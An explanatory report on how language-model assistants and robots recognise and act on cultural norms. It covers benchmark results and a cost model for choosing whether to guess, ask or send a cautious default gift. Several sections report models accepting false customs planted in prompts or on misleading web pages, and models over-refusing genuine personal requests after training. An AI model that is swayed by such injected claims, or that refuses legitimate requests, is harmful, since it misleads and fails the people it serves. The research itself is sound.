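The two explanations probably apply to different norms. Taarof has a name, set phrases and its own literature, so a prompt in Persian can draw out what the model knows about it. Norms about eating on a bus in a particular country have none of these. For named customs, developers should try prompting in the local language, giving examples and asking the model to list the relevant norms. For ordinary behaviour, giving the agent survey ratings, where they exist, is safer than asking the model to estimate them.

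Compression also affects whether an agent asks for help. Suppose the true average rating for eating on a bus is +0.9 in one society and −0.3 in another. A model that has the right midpoint and ranks the societies correctly, but shrinks the gap between them to 0.47 of its true size, would estimate about +0.58 and +0.02. Both estimates are positive, so the assistant would order the hot meal for guests from either society. It would also have no reason to ask where a guest comes from, because the answer wouldn't change the order.

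## Whether models work out the setting and act on it

An assistant can know that clocks make bad presents in Shanghai and still order one for a colleague. To avoid the mistake, it has to notice that the colleague's family may follow Chinese customs, recall the custom about clocks, and choose a different present. Researchers have tested these steps separately, and language models do much better at recognising someone's background than at acting on it.

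### From a cue to an answer

Miao and colleagues built CAPRI, a set of 4,992 short conversations, to measure the two abilities side by side. The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture, and the main questions cover temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. For example, if the question is what temperature the picture shows, a French user should get an answer like 40 °C and an American user 104 °F.

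The researchers gave the models each conversation at six levels of cue:

- the final question with no conversation before it
- a conversation with neutral wording, such as "an online platform"
- a conversation that stops after one cue, such as the French shop Fnac
- a conversation that stops after two cues, for example the shop and a phone number in the French format
- the whole conversation, with both cues
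- the neutral conversation, but with the user saying "I am from France"

In one task, the model had to name the user's country. In the other, it had to answer the question in a way that suited the user, and the researchers scored only the unit it used.

With no cue, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to around 80%, and two made it almost perfect. The models chose the right unit 30–60% of the time without a cue, because a model can often guess a plausible unit from the picture, but their choice of unit improved much more slowly as cues were added. Models that could identify a French user nearly every time still often gave that user the wrong unit. When the user stated the country, this gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2.

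Most of the gap between recognising the user's country and choosing the right unit closed when Miao and colleagues told the models to infer the user's background before answering. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the largest Qwen and Gemma models chose the right unit about as often as they recognised the country. Letting the models reason with a prompt that didn't mention culture also helped, but less. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models kept a clear gap even when told to infer the user's background.

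Units are a much easier test than manners, because each question has one right answer that nearly everybody in the country accepts. The researchers left the United Kingdom out of the questions on distance and room size because people there use both systems. A model can also be right by luck, since nine of the ten countries measure temperature in Celsius. The instructions told the models to suit the answer to the user, and an assistant on an errand may not be told to do that. A model that fails this test is therefore unlikely to do better with presents, and even a model that passes may choose the wrong one.

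CAPRI also includes vaguer questions with no right answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". For these, the researchers measured how often stating the user's country changed a model's answer. It did so in only about 3–9% of cases on average, depending on the model. This isn't clearly a failure, because nobody has established how much the answers should change. But how warm a card should sound is also a matter of degree, and a cue about the recipient's background may have just as little effect on it.

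### What models assume when nobody names a place

When the CAPRI question came with no conversation, the models most often said they didn't know the user's country, which is correct. When they guessed, they most often named the United States, and one Qwen model did so 94% of the time. Yet the same models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans seldom use, but gave prices in dollars. A model's assumptions may not all match one country, so asking an assistant which country it is assuming won't necessarily tell a developer whose gift customs it will follow.

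*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions with 44 questions whose answers depend on a place the question doesn't name, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied the answers for 49 places where people speak those languages. The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

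In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses. It would have appeared in about 26% if the models had favoured no place, because some countries share answers with the United States. But the 50% includes every response that mentioned the American answer, even beside the right one:

- In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one for no good reason.
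- In 8.7%, several answers were valid for the language and the model chose the one that matched the United States. For example, it answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number.
- In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the American constitution.

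Most of the other answers happened to be the same in both places. An unnecessary American answer does little harm in a chat, where the reader can ignore it. But an assistant choosing a present has to settle on one, so the roughly 15% of responses that favored the American answer better indicate the mistakes it is likely to make.

The models also favoured some places over others that share a language. In Spanish, they gave answers valid for Spain, Mexico and Argentina too often and answers valid for Honduras and Bolivia too rarely. In French, they favoured France over Haiti and Mali. They generally favoured places with more speakers, much as models in the INDICA test favoured the customs of Central and North India over those of other Indian regions.

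The American bias was weakest on leisure and culture, the topic closest to manners, where American answers appeared only 7 percentage points more often than expected. But this was also the topic on which the models most strongly favoured some countries over others that share the same language. An assistant that receives a request in Spanish for a family in Honduras may therefore be more likely to follow a Mexican custom than an American one. This is a guess, because the questions were about facts, on subjects such as sport and retirement, and none were about politeness.

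Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared raw language models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In every model family they compared, the tuned versions gave American answers more often but treated countries that share a language more evenly. They tended to list several countries' answers, usually including the American one. The test doesn't show which answer they would pick if they had to choose one.

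Naming the place removed much of the ambiguity but not all of the bias. Among models that answered more than 70% of these clearer questions correctly, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes.

### Recognising a custom and recommending it

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested models directly on manners using CultureLens, a collection of 9,261 scenarios based on the Cultural Atlas's profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. According to the Atlas, a host in Indonesia should put it aside to open later.

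The researchers varied whether they told the model the country, a value behind the custom, the custom itself, or a false version of it ("Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving"). The model either chose between two behaviours or wrote advice in its own words. Two other language models judged whether the advice matched the Atlas, and these judges agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

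The table shows how often the written advice matched.

| What the model received with the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True custom, no country | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

All the prompts were in English, and when a prompt named no country, the models leaned towards the customs of English-speaking countries. Their advice matched the Atlas 22–26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country cut this difference to 7–9 points. Consistent with this lean, naming the United States changed the models' internal states less than naming any other country did.

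Given only the country, the models chose the right behaviour from two options in 76–87% of scenarios but recommended it in only 58–75%. Arif and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a custom without producing it. But guessing could explain much of this difference, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. A score of 76–87% therefore suggests that the models recognised the right behaviour in only about 51–75% of scenarios, which is close to how often they recommended it. CAPRI is better evidence of a gap between knowing and applying, because a model is much less likely to name the right country by luck.

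Some of the unsuccessful advice was incomplete rather than wrong. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, a book and a long walk. It left out family, with whom people there are expected to spend much of their free time. When the researchers also stated the relevant value, Gemma put visiting family first. Across the scenarios that had a stated value, adding it to a prompt that already named the country raised the share of matching advice by 8–13 points. A principal who tells the assistant "her family cares a lot about tradition" may therefore improve its choice of gift without knowing any gift customs.

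Cheng and colleagues looked at more open conversation and counted only actual violations. For each norm in the NormAd collection, they generated 40 requests, which varied in what the user wanted, how the norm came into it, and whether the user named the country. They scored norms between people separately from norms for AI systems. A model violates the first kind when it encourages the user to break the norm, for instance by telling a dinner guest in Egypt to eat everything on the plate, and the second when its own reply is inappropriate, such as bringing up a Canadian user's personal wealth uninvited.

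| Model | Norms between people: no country | Norms between people: country named | Norms for AI systems: no country | Norms for AI systems: country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country led to a clear improvement only for Gemini, and only with norms between people. All three models broke fewer norms for Western countries such as Sweden than for China or South Korea. These rates date from mid-2025 and are rough, because language models decided which norms were relevant and whether a reply broke them, and the researchers had not checked those judgments with human experts. The rates look better than the CultureLens results partly because this test doesn't count leaving out a custom as a breach.

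An assistant on the gift errand could make both kinds of mistake. It could lead the principal to break a norm between people by advising him to send a clock. It could also break a norm itself by being too familiar when it answers the colleague's messages.

### When the prompt contains a false custom

When the researchers stated a false custom (the last row of the CultureLens table), all three models gave worse advice than when they had no cultural information. This is the most worrying result in the table for an agent that looks things up. For example, given only the country, Llama correctly said that guests in Sweden may politely decline a second helping, but when given a statement that declining is impolite, it presented this as the Swedish custom.

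How the researchers worded the false custom made a large difference. The next table shows how often the models still gave the right advice.

| How the prompt presented the false custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

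Qwen seemed much more resistant to false customs than the other models until the custom came with a source. An assistant that finds a mistaken gift rule on an etiquette site would see it in this form, which was the most persuasive. A developer could add a note of doubt to everything the assistant retrieves, but Arif and colleagues tested these wordings only on false customs, and the same note might make a model ignore true ones.

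Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept false claims about customs and made almost no difference to Qwen. It also made models more likely to accept true claims. Qwen called the documented Saudi gesture for "come here" "incorrect or even rude" when no country was named, but replied "You are absolutely correct" when Saudi Arabia was named. Naming a country seems to make any claim about customs more believable to the models, true or false.

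The researchers then tested whether a false custom in the prompt erases what a model knows or only overrides it. A language model draws on earlier words through a process called attention. In Llama and Gemma, they blocked attention to the words that stated the false custom. Llama's share of correct advice rose from 18% to 58%, and Gemma's from 14% to 67%. Both figures were almost the same as when the prompt contained no false custom.

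The effect was strongest where the model had given the right advice when told only the country. In those scenarios, blocking the false custom raised Llama's share from 26% to 89% and Gemma's from 18% to 86%. In the remaining scenarios, Llama's share reached only 14% and Gemma's 26%. The models therefore still had the right answer, but the false statement had overridden it. The researchers couldn't block attention in the same way in Qwen, but erasing its internal record of the false custom early on had a similar effect.

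Models process text in a series of layers, and the false custom took effect in only a few of them. Blocking it in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. True customs took effect at about the same depth as false ones, so the models seem to do little to check a custom against their existing knowledge before using it. A model's internal state just before it wrote its first word also predicted fairly well whether it would resist a false custom.

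This suggests that teaching models more customs won't solve the problem on its own. Training the models to give the right advice for each country improved their answers by 5–12 points when they were given only the country. But when they were given a false custom, their share of right advice fell to 4–15%. Adding training examples that corrected false customs raised that share to 85–92%, and it was just as high for eight countries left out of the training. However, the models then followed true customs 5–7 points less often than before any training.

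All three models are small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may resist false customs better.

### When a person wants something else

A model is not always right to resist a custom that CultureLens labels "false". The label means that the custom contradicts the Cultural Atlas's account of a country, but the custom may still be true of a particular family. If the assistant asks the principal about his colleague and the principal replies "They always open presents straight away", it should believe him over the Atlas, because asking is pointless if it dismisses every such reply.

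Arif and colleagues also tested scenarios in which someone asks for something other than the custom, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Before extra training, the three models recommended doing what the person asked in 75–84% of cases. After training to resist false claims about a country's customs, they did so in only 21–36%, having learned to treat a personal request as such a claim.

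The researchers corrected this by also training Llama on examples of genuine requests. It then respected the request in every test case and nearly always mentioned that the usual custom differs. But it also became a little easier to mislead. When the prompt stated a false custom without naming a country, Llama gave the right advice 67% of the time, down from 80% before the added training. The requests were all genuine and similarly worded, so the test doesn't show whether someone could get the model to accept a false custom by phrasing it as a request.

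An assistant's notes should therefore record whether a statement describes a country's customs or a person's wish. If the notes say "Her mother asked us not to send a clock", the assistant should follow that request even if an etiquette guide disagrees. It should check a claim from an unknown website, such as "Clocks are fine in China now", before relying on it.

### From advice to action

Giving good advice in a chat is easier for a model than remembering a custom in the middle of a task. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) used the CASA test, which covers 17 countries, to compare models working as ordinary chatbots with models working as agents on a shopping site and a discussion forum. In one request, which closely resembles the errand for the colleague, the user wants a clock with a loud tick for a friend in China who has just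 had a baby.

The researchers wrote 618 requests that broke a norm, and native speakers from each country confirmed the norms. The table shows how often the models' responses acknowledged the problem.

| Model | Shopping: chat | Shopping: agent | Forum: chat | Forum: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 9.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 7.9% | 57.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 5.4% | 46.9% | 6.0% |
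| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 12.2% | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% | 2.5% | 53.4% | 1.2% |

All but one of the agents noticed fewer than 10% of the problems, and all but one did worse than the same model in chat. Qiu and colleagues suspect that an agent reduces the request to search terms. An agent that turns the errand into a search for "loud ticking clock" has dropped the words "friend", "baby" and "China", which would have revealed the problem.

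In a second test, the request was harmless but the website was misleading. For example, the user asked for a present for the friend in China, and the shop's page listed only loud clocks. The agents picked an unsuitable item in 25–46% of shopping tasks and relied on misleading comments in 15–57% of forum tasks. The lower rates don't necessarily reflect more attention to local norms, because an agent also passed if it searched elsewhere or gave up for an unrelated reason.

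The agents noticed more problems when the researchers told them to stop if a request violated a cultural norm and gave them two worked examples. GPT-4 then noticed 32% of the problems in shopping and 53% on the forum. But its rate of helpful responses to harmless shopping requests fell from 91% to 72%. The instructions evidently didn't help with the misleading pages, from which it chose unsuitable goods slightly more often (40%, up from 35%).

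The 2024 rates don't show how often today's agents would buy the clock, because they are far more capable. Even the best agent tested, GPT-4o, completed fewer than 10% of ordinary tasks on similar websites, so some of its failures with norms may have been failures to use the site. The comparison between chat and action is more likely to still hold, but confirming that would require repeating the test with current models. CAPRI, CultureLens and the other newer tests described here can't confirm it, because the models in them only answer questions or give advice.

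They also leave out household robots, which get their cues from a room instead of a conversation. A robot may learn more about a home from a row of shoes by the door or a closed bedroom than from the country it is in. To act on such a cue, the robot has to remember it while doing something else, such as looking for the laundry. Developers of robots and shopping agents could borrow the instruction that worked in CAPRI and have the agent state whose norms probably apply before it plans the task. That instruction worked for choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but developers would need to test whether it also works when the agent is busy with another task.

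## What a breach, a question and a cautious default each cost

Even an assistant that knows the customs and follows them will be unsure about some households. It should then weigh how bad it would be to offend the colleague, interrupt the principal or send a dull present. If it treats these as equally bad, it will often make the wrong choice.

### Comparing the three policies

A simple comparison needs five quantities:

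- p, the chance that the agent's best guess is right
- b, the cost of a breach
- q, the cost of a question
- e, the chance that the answer misleads the agent
- d, the cost of a cautious default

On average, guessing costs (1 − p) × b, asking costs q + e × b, and the default costs d.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 10, q is 1, e is 0.02 and d is 2. The unit is the nuisance of one short message to the principal, so a b of 10 means that he would put up with ten messages to avoid offending his colleague. Asking then costs 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2, and guessing is better only if p is above 0.88. The Manchester assistant was 70% sure that the household follows British customs. Sending the clock would therefore cost 3 on average and the blanket would cost 2, so the assistant should ask.

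If the principal is in meetings all day, a question might cost 3 instead of 1. Asking then costs 3.2 in total, more than the blanket default, and the blanket default is the best choice whenever p is below 0.8. The table shows how other changes affect the choice when p stays at 0.7.

| Situation | Send the clock | Ask | Send the blanket | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Ask |
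| Principal is busy (q = 3) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | Blanket |
| Answer may be mere politeness (e = 0.2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Blanket |
| Breach is minor (b = 2) | 0.6 | 1.04 | 2.0 | Clock |
| Breach is very serious (b = 100) | 30.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Blanket |

In the last row, asking has a higher cost than the blanket, which may be surprising when so much is at stake. The reason is that a question leaves a 2% chance of a bad answer, and 2% of a very serious breach is still large. The formula also favors the blanket by assuming that it never offends anyone. If it offended 1% of families, its cost in that row would rise to 3, the same as asking.

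### When the agent is too sure of itself

An assistant that is 95% sure a family follows British customs will put the cost of guessing at 0.5 and send the clock. If the true chance is 70%, the cost is 3. Over 100 errands like this one, the assistant would offend thirty families instead of the five it expected.

Too little confidence does less damage than too much. With the starting figures, an agent wastes 1.2 if it asks when its guess was certain to be right, and 8.8, the difference between a breach and a question, if it guesses when it was certain to be wrong. An agent that doesn't know how far to trust its own estimate should therefore round it down.

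Language models tend to guess when they should ask, which is the costlier mistake. The models that Su and Cardie tested seldom asked for clarification, yet they answered only 46% of ambiguous questions correctly on average. Giving them Wikipedia passages raised this to 55%, at which guessing would cost 4.5 on the starting figures. The passages also made the models more likely to call a question clear, but no better at recognising ambiguous ones. An assistant that has just read an etiquette guide may likewise become surer of its guess than the guide justifies. The questions were factual, so the exact rates may not apply to presents.

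### What people do about a breach

In many countries, people think it best to let a small breach pass. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports how 22,863 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, the appropriateness of responses to breaches such as singing in a library, sleeping in a restaurant and wearing headphones at a funeral. Doing nothing averaged 2.67, an angry remark 2.61, gossip 2.40 and avoiding the offender in future 2.02. Doing nothing scored highest in 31 countries and the angry remark in the other 26.

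Some of these responses harm the offender more than others. A remark at least tells the principal what went wrong, so he can apologise. If the colleague stops inviting him, he loses a friend and may never learn why. Thailand was the only country where people rated avoidance above every other form of disapproval, so a breach there could do the offender more harm than an equally rude one elsewhere, though the survey didn't measure such harm.

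A country's preferences were also fairly stable across different kinds of breach. The researchers compared the main scores with scores from a single scene in which someone depletes a shared resource, and the two correlated at 0.92 for gossip and 0.66 for avoidance. An agent that knows how people in a country respond to one breach therefore has some idea of how they would respond to another. But the scenes were hypothetical, most participants were students in cities, and no scene involved a gift.

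How much people mind also seems to vary. Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, surveyed 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. The Chinese participants judged uncivil people more immoral than the British participants did, and reported doing more to correct them. The families who would object to the clock are the ones who follow Chinese customs, so the assistant should base b on their likely reaction, not on what a typical person in Manchester would feel. However, the survey covered incivility, which is a different sort of offence from a badly chosen present.

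### Why complaints are a poor measure

Counting complaints may be an unreliable way to estimate b, because people who are bothered often say nothing. In a field experiment in Bonn and Cologne, reported in *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities* (Winter and Zhang, 2018), actors dropped a coffee cup near a bin just as a pedestrian approached. Only 10.2% of pedestrians spoke up in 3,249 trials. In a separate survey in the same neighbourhoods, 84.6% of people said littering would bother them very much, and 55.5% said they would speak up. If the survey answers were honest, roughly eight people were bothered for each one who said so.

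Complaints may not even show which breaches are worse. In the 57-country survey, people almost everywhere thought disapproval more appropriate when the breach was more serious. But *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment in which strangers were no more likely to confront an offender, or to withhold help from one, when the violation was worse. People also worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious. The Dutch diary study was consistent with this. An assistant that receives no complaint about the clock should therefore leave b unchanged.

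### Whether outsiders get more leeway

The principal might hope that his colleague will forgive a mistake because he doesn't know her family's customs. In *Pragmatics and social meaning*, Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou found a related kind of forgiveness in how people interpret speech. They told 126 Americans about a student who looks in a fridge containing bananas, apples and pears, and tells a friend only about the bananas and apples. Half read that she was Emma from Boston, and half that she was Yuqi from China. When asked why she left out the pears, 40% of those who read about Emma gave a reason she couldn't have mentioned them, such as not having noticed them. Among those who read about Yuqi, 76% gave such a reason, often that she might not know the word. The rest thought that the student had chosen not to mention the pears, for example because she wanted to keep them. In later experiments,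 people were also more willing to give a second chance to a teacher who had left something out if the teacher was a non-native speaker.

If people judge presents in the same way, a clock from someone who couldn't have known better will seem clumsy but not hostile. Using an AI assistant may weaken that excuse. A colleague who learns that the principal used an assistant that knows a lot about China may wonder why it didn't warn him. A card in perfect Mandarin could have the same effect, because it suggests that the sender knows the customs too. Both are guesses, since the experiments involved neither presents nor AI.

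The German littering experiment found the opposite. Pedestrians reprimanded actors with a visible migration background in 15.3% of trials and native German actors in 7.1%. Both native pedestrians (19.1% against 8.7%) and minority pedestrians (7.7% against 3.9%) reprimanded the minority actors more often. Winter and Zhang attribute this to the lower status of minorities in German society. Almost everyone also knows that littering is wrong, so pedestrians had little reason to think the actors didn't know the norm. Leniency probably depends on whether the offender could plausibly not have known the norm and on how people regard the offender's apparent group.

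Psychologists have also studied the "black sheep effect", in which people judge members of their own group more harshly than outsiders for the same offence. Research at Cornell University, described by Magnus-Sharpe (2023), found this for moral offences, apparently because people see a breach by one of their own as a greater threat to the group. *Membership status and subjective group dynamics* (Pinto, Marques and colleagues, 2010) found that people were hardest on full members of their own group and easier on newcomers, though its three experiments had only 50, 95 and 75 participants.

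In *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023) point out that such small samples tend to exaggerate effects. They ran six experiments with 1,132 people in the United States and France and found no difference in how participants judged insiders and outsiders (an effect of −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.07). This is better evidence than the small experiments, but the participants judged brawling sports fans, homophobic opinions and a dogmatic personality, and outsiders can't excuse any of those by saying they didn't know the local norm.

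An agent should therefore not assume that people will go easy on its principal because he is foreign. In this example, the decision is the same whether they do or not. If leniency halved b to 5, the expected loss would be 1.5 for the clock, 1.1 for the question and 2 for the blanket. If prejudice doubled b to 20, the losses would be 6, 1.4 and 2. The question has the smallest loss in both cases, so the assistant should ask.

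People may also judge the agent itself. Joosse et al. found that people are lenient towards robots, which helps a robot that stands too close. That leniency may not help the principal, because the colleague who receives the clock sees it as the principal's present.

### What a question costs

A developer can use the rate at which an agent asks questions to work out how much bother would be acceptable, though the rate doesn't measure how much the questions actually bother people. In KnowNo's kitchen test, the robot asked for help about 2.7 times for each mistake it avoided, so asking at that rate is worthwhile if a mistake is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a question. Giving an offensive present would easily be that bad, but using the wrong shade of wrapping paper probably wouldn't.

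Needless questions make each useful one more of a burden on the principal. Suppose an assistant with the error rates that Su and Cardie measured for GPT-4o handles 1,000 errands, 100 of them really ambiguous, and asks whenever it thinks it sees ambiguity. It will ask about 80 useful questions and almost 560 needless ones. The principal then answers about eight questions for every one that helps, so the burden of a useful question is effectively 8 instead of 1. This makes the blanket a much better choice, unless the agent first drops the questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does.

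The agent also has to ask about the right thing. Su and Cardie compared models' explanations with human ones for questions the models had correctly identified as ambiguous. The models too often attributed the ambiguity to a name that several people or things share, and too seldom to scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War means a continent or a single battle. An assistant with this tendency might use up a question on which Dr Chen the principal means, and still have to guess whether "her family" includes the grandmother.

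Frequent questions can raise e, the chance of a wrong answer, as well as q, the cost of asking, because a tired principal answers carelessly. If one answer in ten were wrong, asking would cost 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is no better than sending the blanket.

### What a cautious default costs

A blanket may be a duller present than the recipient could have had. This cost is easy to overlook because nobody complains about a blanket. On the earlier figures, the clock would have been the better present 43.5% of the time. For the blanket to cost 2 on average, each of those disappointments would have to cost about 4.6, nearly half as much as an offence. That seems too high for a new parent who receives a soft blanket. If each disappointment costs 1, the blanket's average cost, d, falls to about 0.44, which is less than the cost of asking. For a best friend's wedding, where an impersonal present would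 hurt, 2 might be too low.

Cho, Morris and Dow studied how local people judge foreign visitors who adapt to local customs. Their research suggests that some adaptation makes a far better impression than none, according to Markets Insider's *What everyone needs to know when traveling abroad* (2018). A visitor who makes no effort may offend nobody and still seem uninterested. The same could be true of an assistant that sends every family the same blanket and two-line card.

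Copying local customs closely can also count against a visitor. Global Network for Advanced Management's *The Power of 'Diversity Ideologies' in Globalization* (2018) describes the same research, using the example of an American businessman in China who tries to behave exactly like a Chinese one. People who see cultures as separate traditions to preserve judged this more negatively than people who see cultures as constantly influencing each other. The first group seemed to worry that the visitor was hiding his real identity.

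The formula includes no downside for a correct guess, but this research suggests that there sometimes is one. This is another reason for the assistant to leave out the clock without also adding red paper and two of each item.

A developer could compare how bad a breach, a question and a cautious default are on one scale by asking principals how many extra questions a month they would accept to avoid giving one awkward gift (a breach), and how many to avoid giving one dull gift (a cautious default). Their answers would not include how the recipients feel.

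### Undoing a mistake

A breach costs less if somebody can stop it in time. Suppose the parcel doesn't leave until tomorrow. The assistant orders the clock and tells the principal what it chose, and he doesn't have to reply. Reading the message costs him 0.3, and he would catch four out of five mistakes. The plan costs 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.9, which is less than the 1.2 for a question he has to answer. But if he has never heard of the clock taboo, he won't recognise the mistake, and the cost rises to 3.3.

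For a robot, the cautious default is often to leave things alone, which is usually easy to reverse. If the robot leaves a dried umbilical cord on the shelf, somebody can throw the cord away later, so d is close to zero. For personal space, b is small enough that the robot can guess and correct itself.

### When someone else bears the cost

The principal bears the burden of answering questions, but much of the harm from a bad present falls on the colleague, so an assistant that learns only from the principal's reactions can underestimate that harm. Suppose that of the 10 units of harm from the clock, the principal feels only 3, as embarrassment. The assistant would then estimate the expected harm at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for guessing and 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.06 for asking, and would learn to send the clock without asking. With the colleague's share included, the figures are 3 for guessing and 1.2 for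 asking.

Her absence is therefore a reason to set b higher than the principal's behaviour suggests. The principal can fairly tell the assistant to stop asking him questions, since he is the one they interrupt. That instruction rules out a question, but offending his colleague would do just as much harm as before, so the assistant should switch to the blanket cautious default. In a home, the mother who gives the robot its orders may never notice that it upset her son by opening his drawers.

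### Dealing with the same household again

One answer can apply to many errands. Suppose the assistant will send the family ten presents over the years, and the same answer applies to all of them. Asking once costs 1, plus 0.2 per present for the risk that the answer was misleading, for a total of 3. Sending a blanket each time costs 20, and guessing each time costs 30. Even when the principal is busy and a question costs 3, asking costs less than sending blankets by the second present (3.4 against 4).

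The same repetition makes an early mistake more harmful. If the assistant guesses wrong and never checks, it will repeat the mistake every time, and the German experiment suggests that the family may say nothing. If people judge newcomers more gently than full members, as Pinto and colleagues found, the family will forgive the first unsuitable present most easily, but after several years the colleague may reasonably expect the principal to know better.

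A household robot deals with the same people every day, so it has the strongest reason to ask early. One question in the first week about which rooms are private could prevent hundreds of intrusions. The robot should ask again when the household changes, for instance when a child becomes a teenager or a grandparent moves in.
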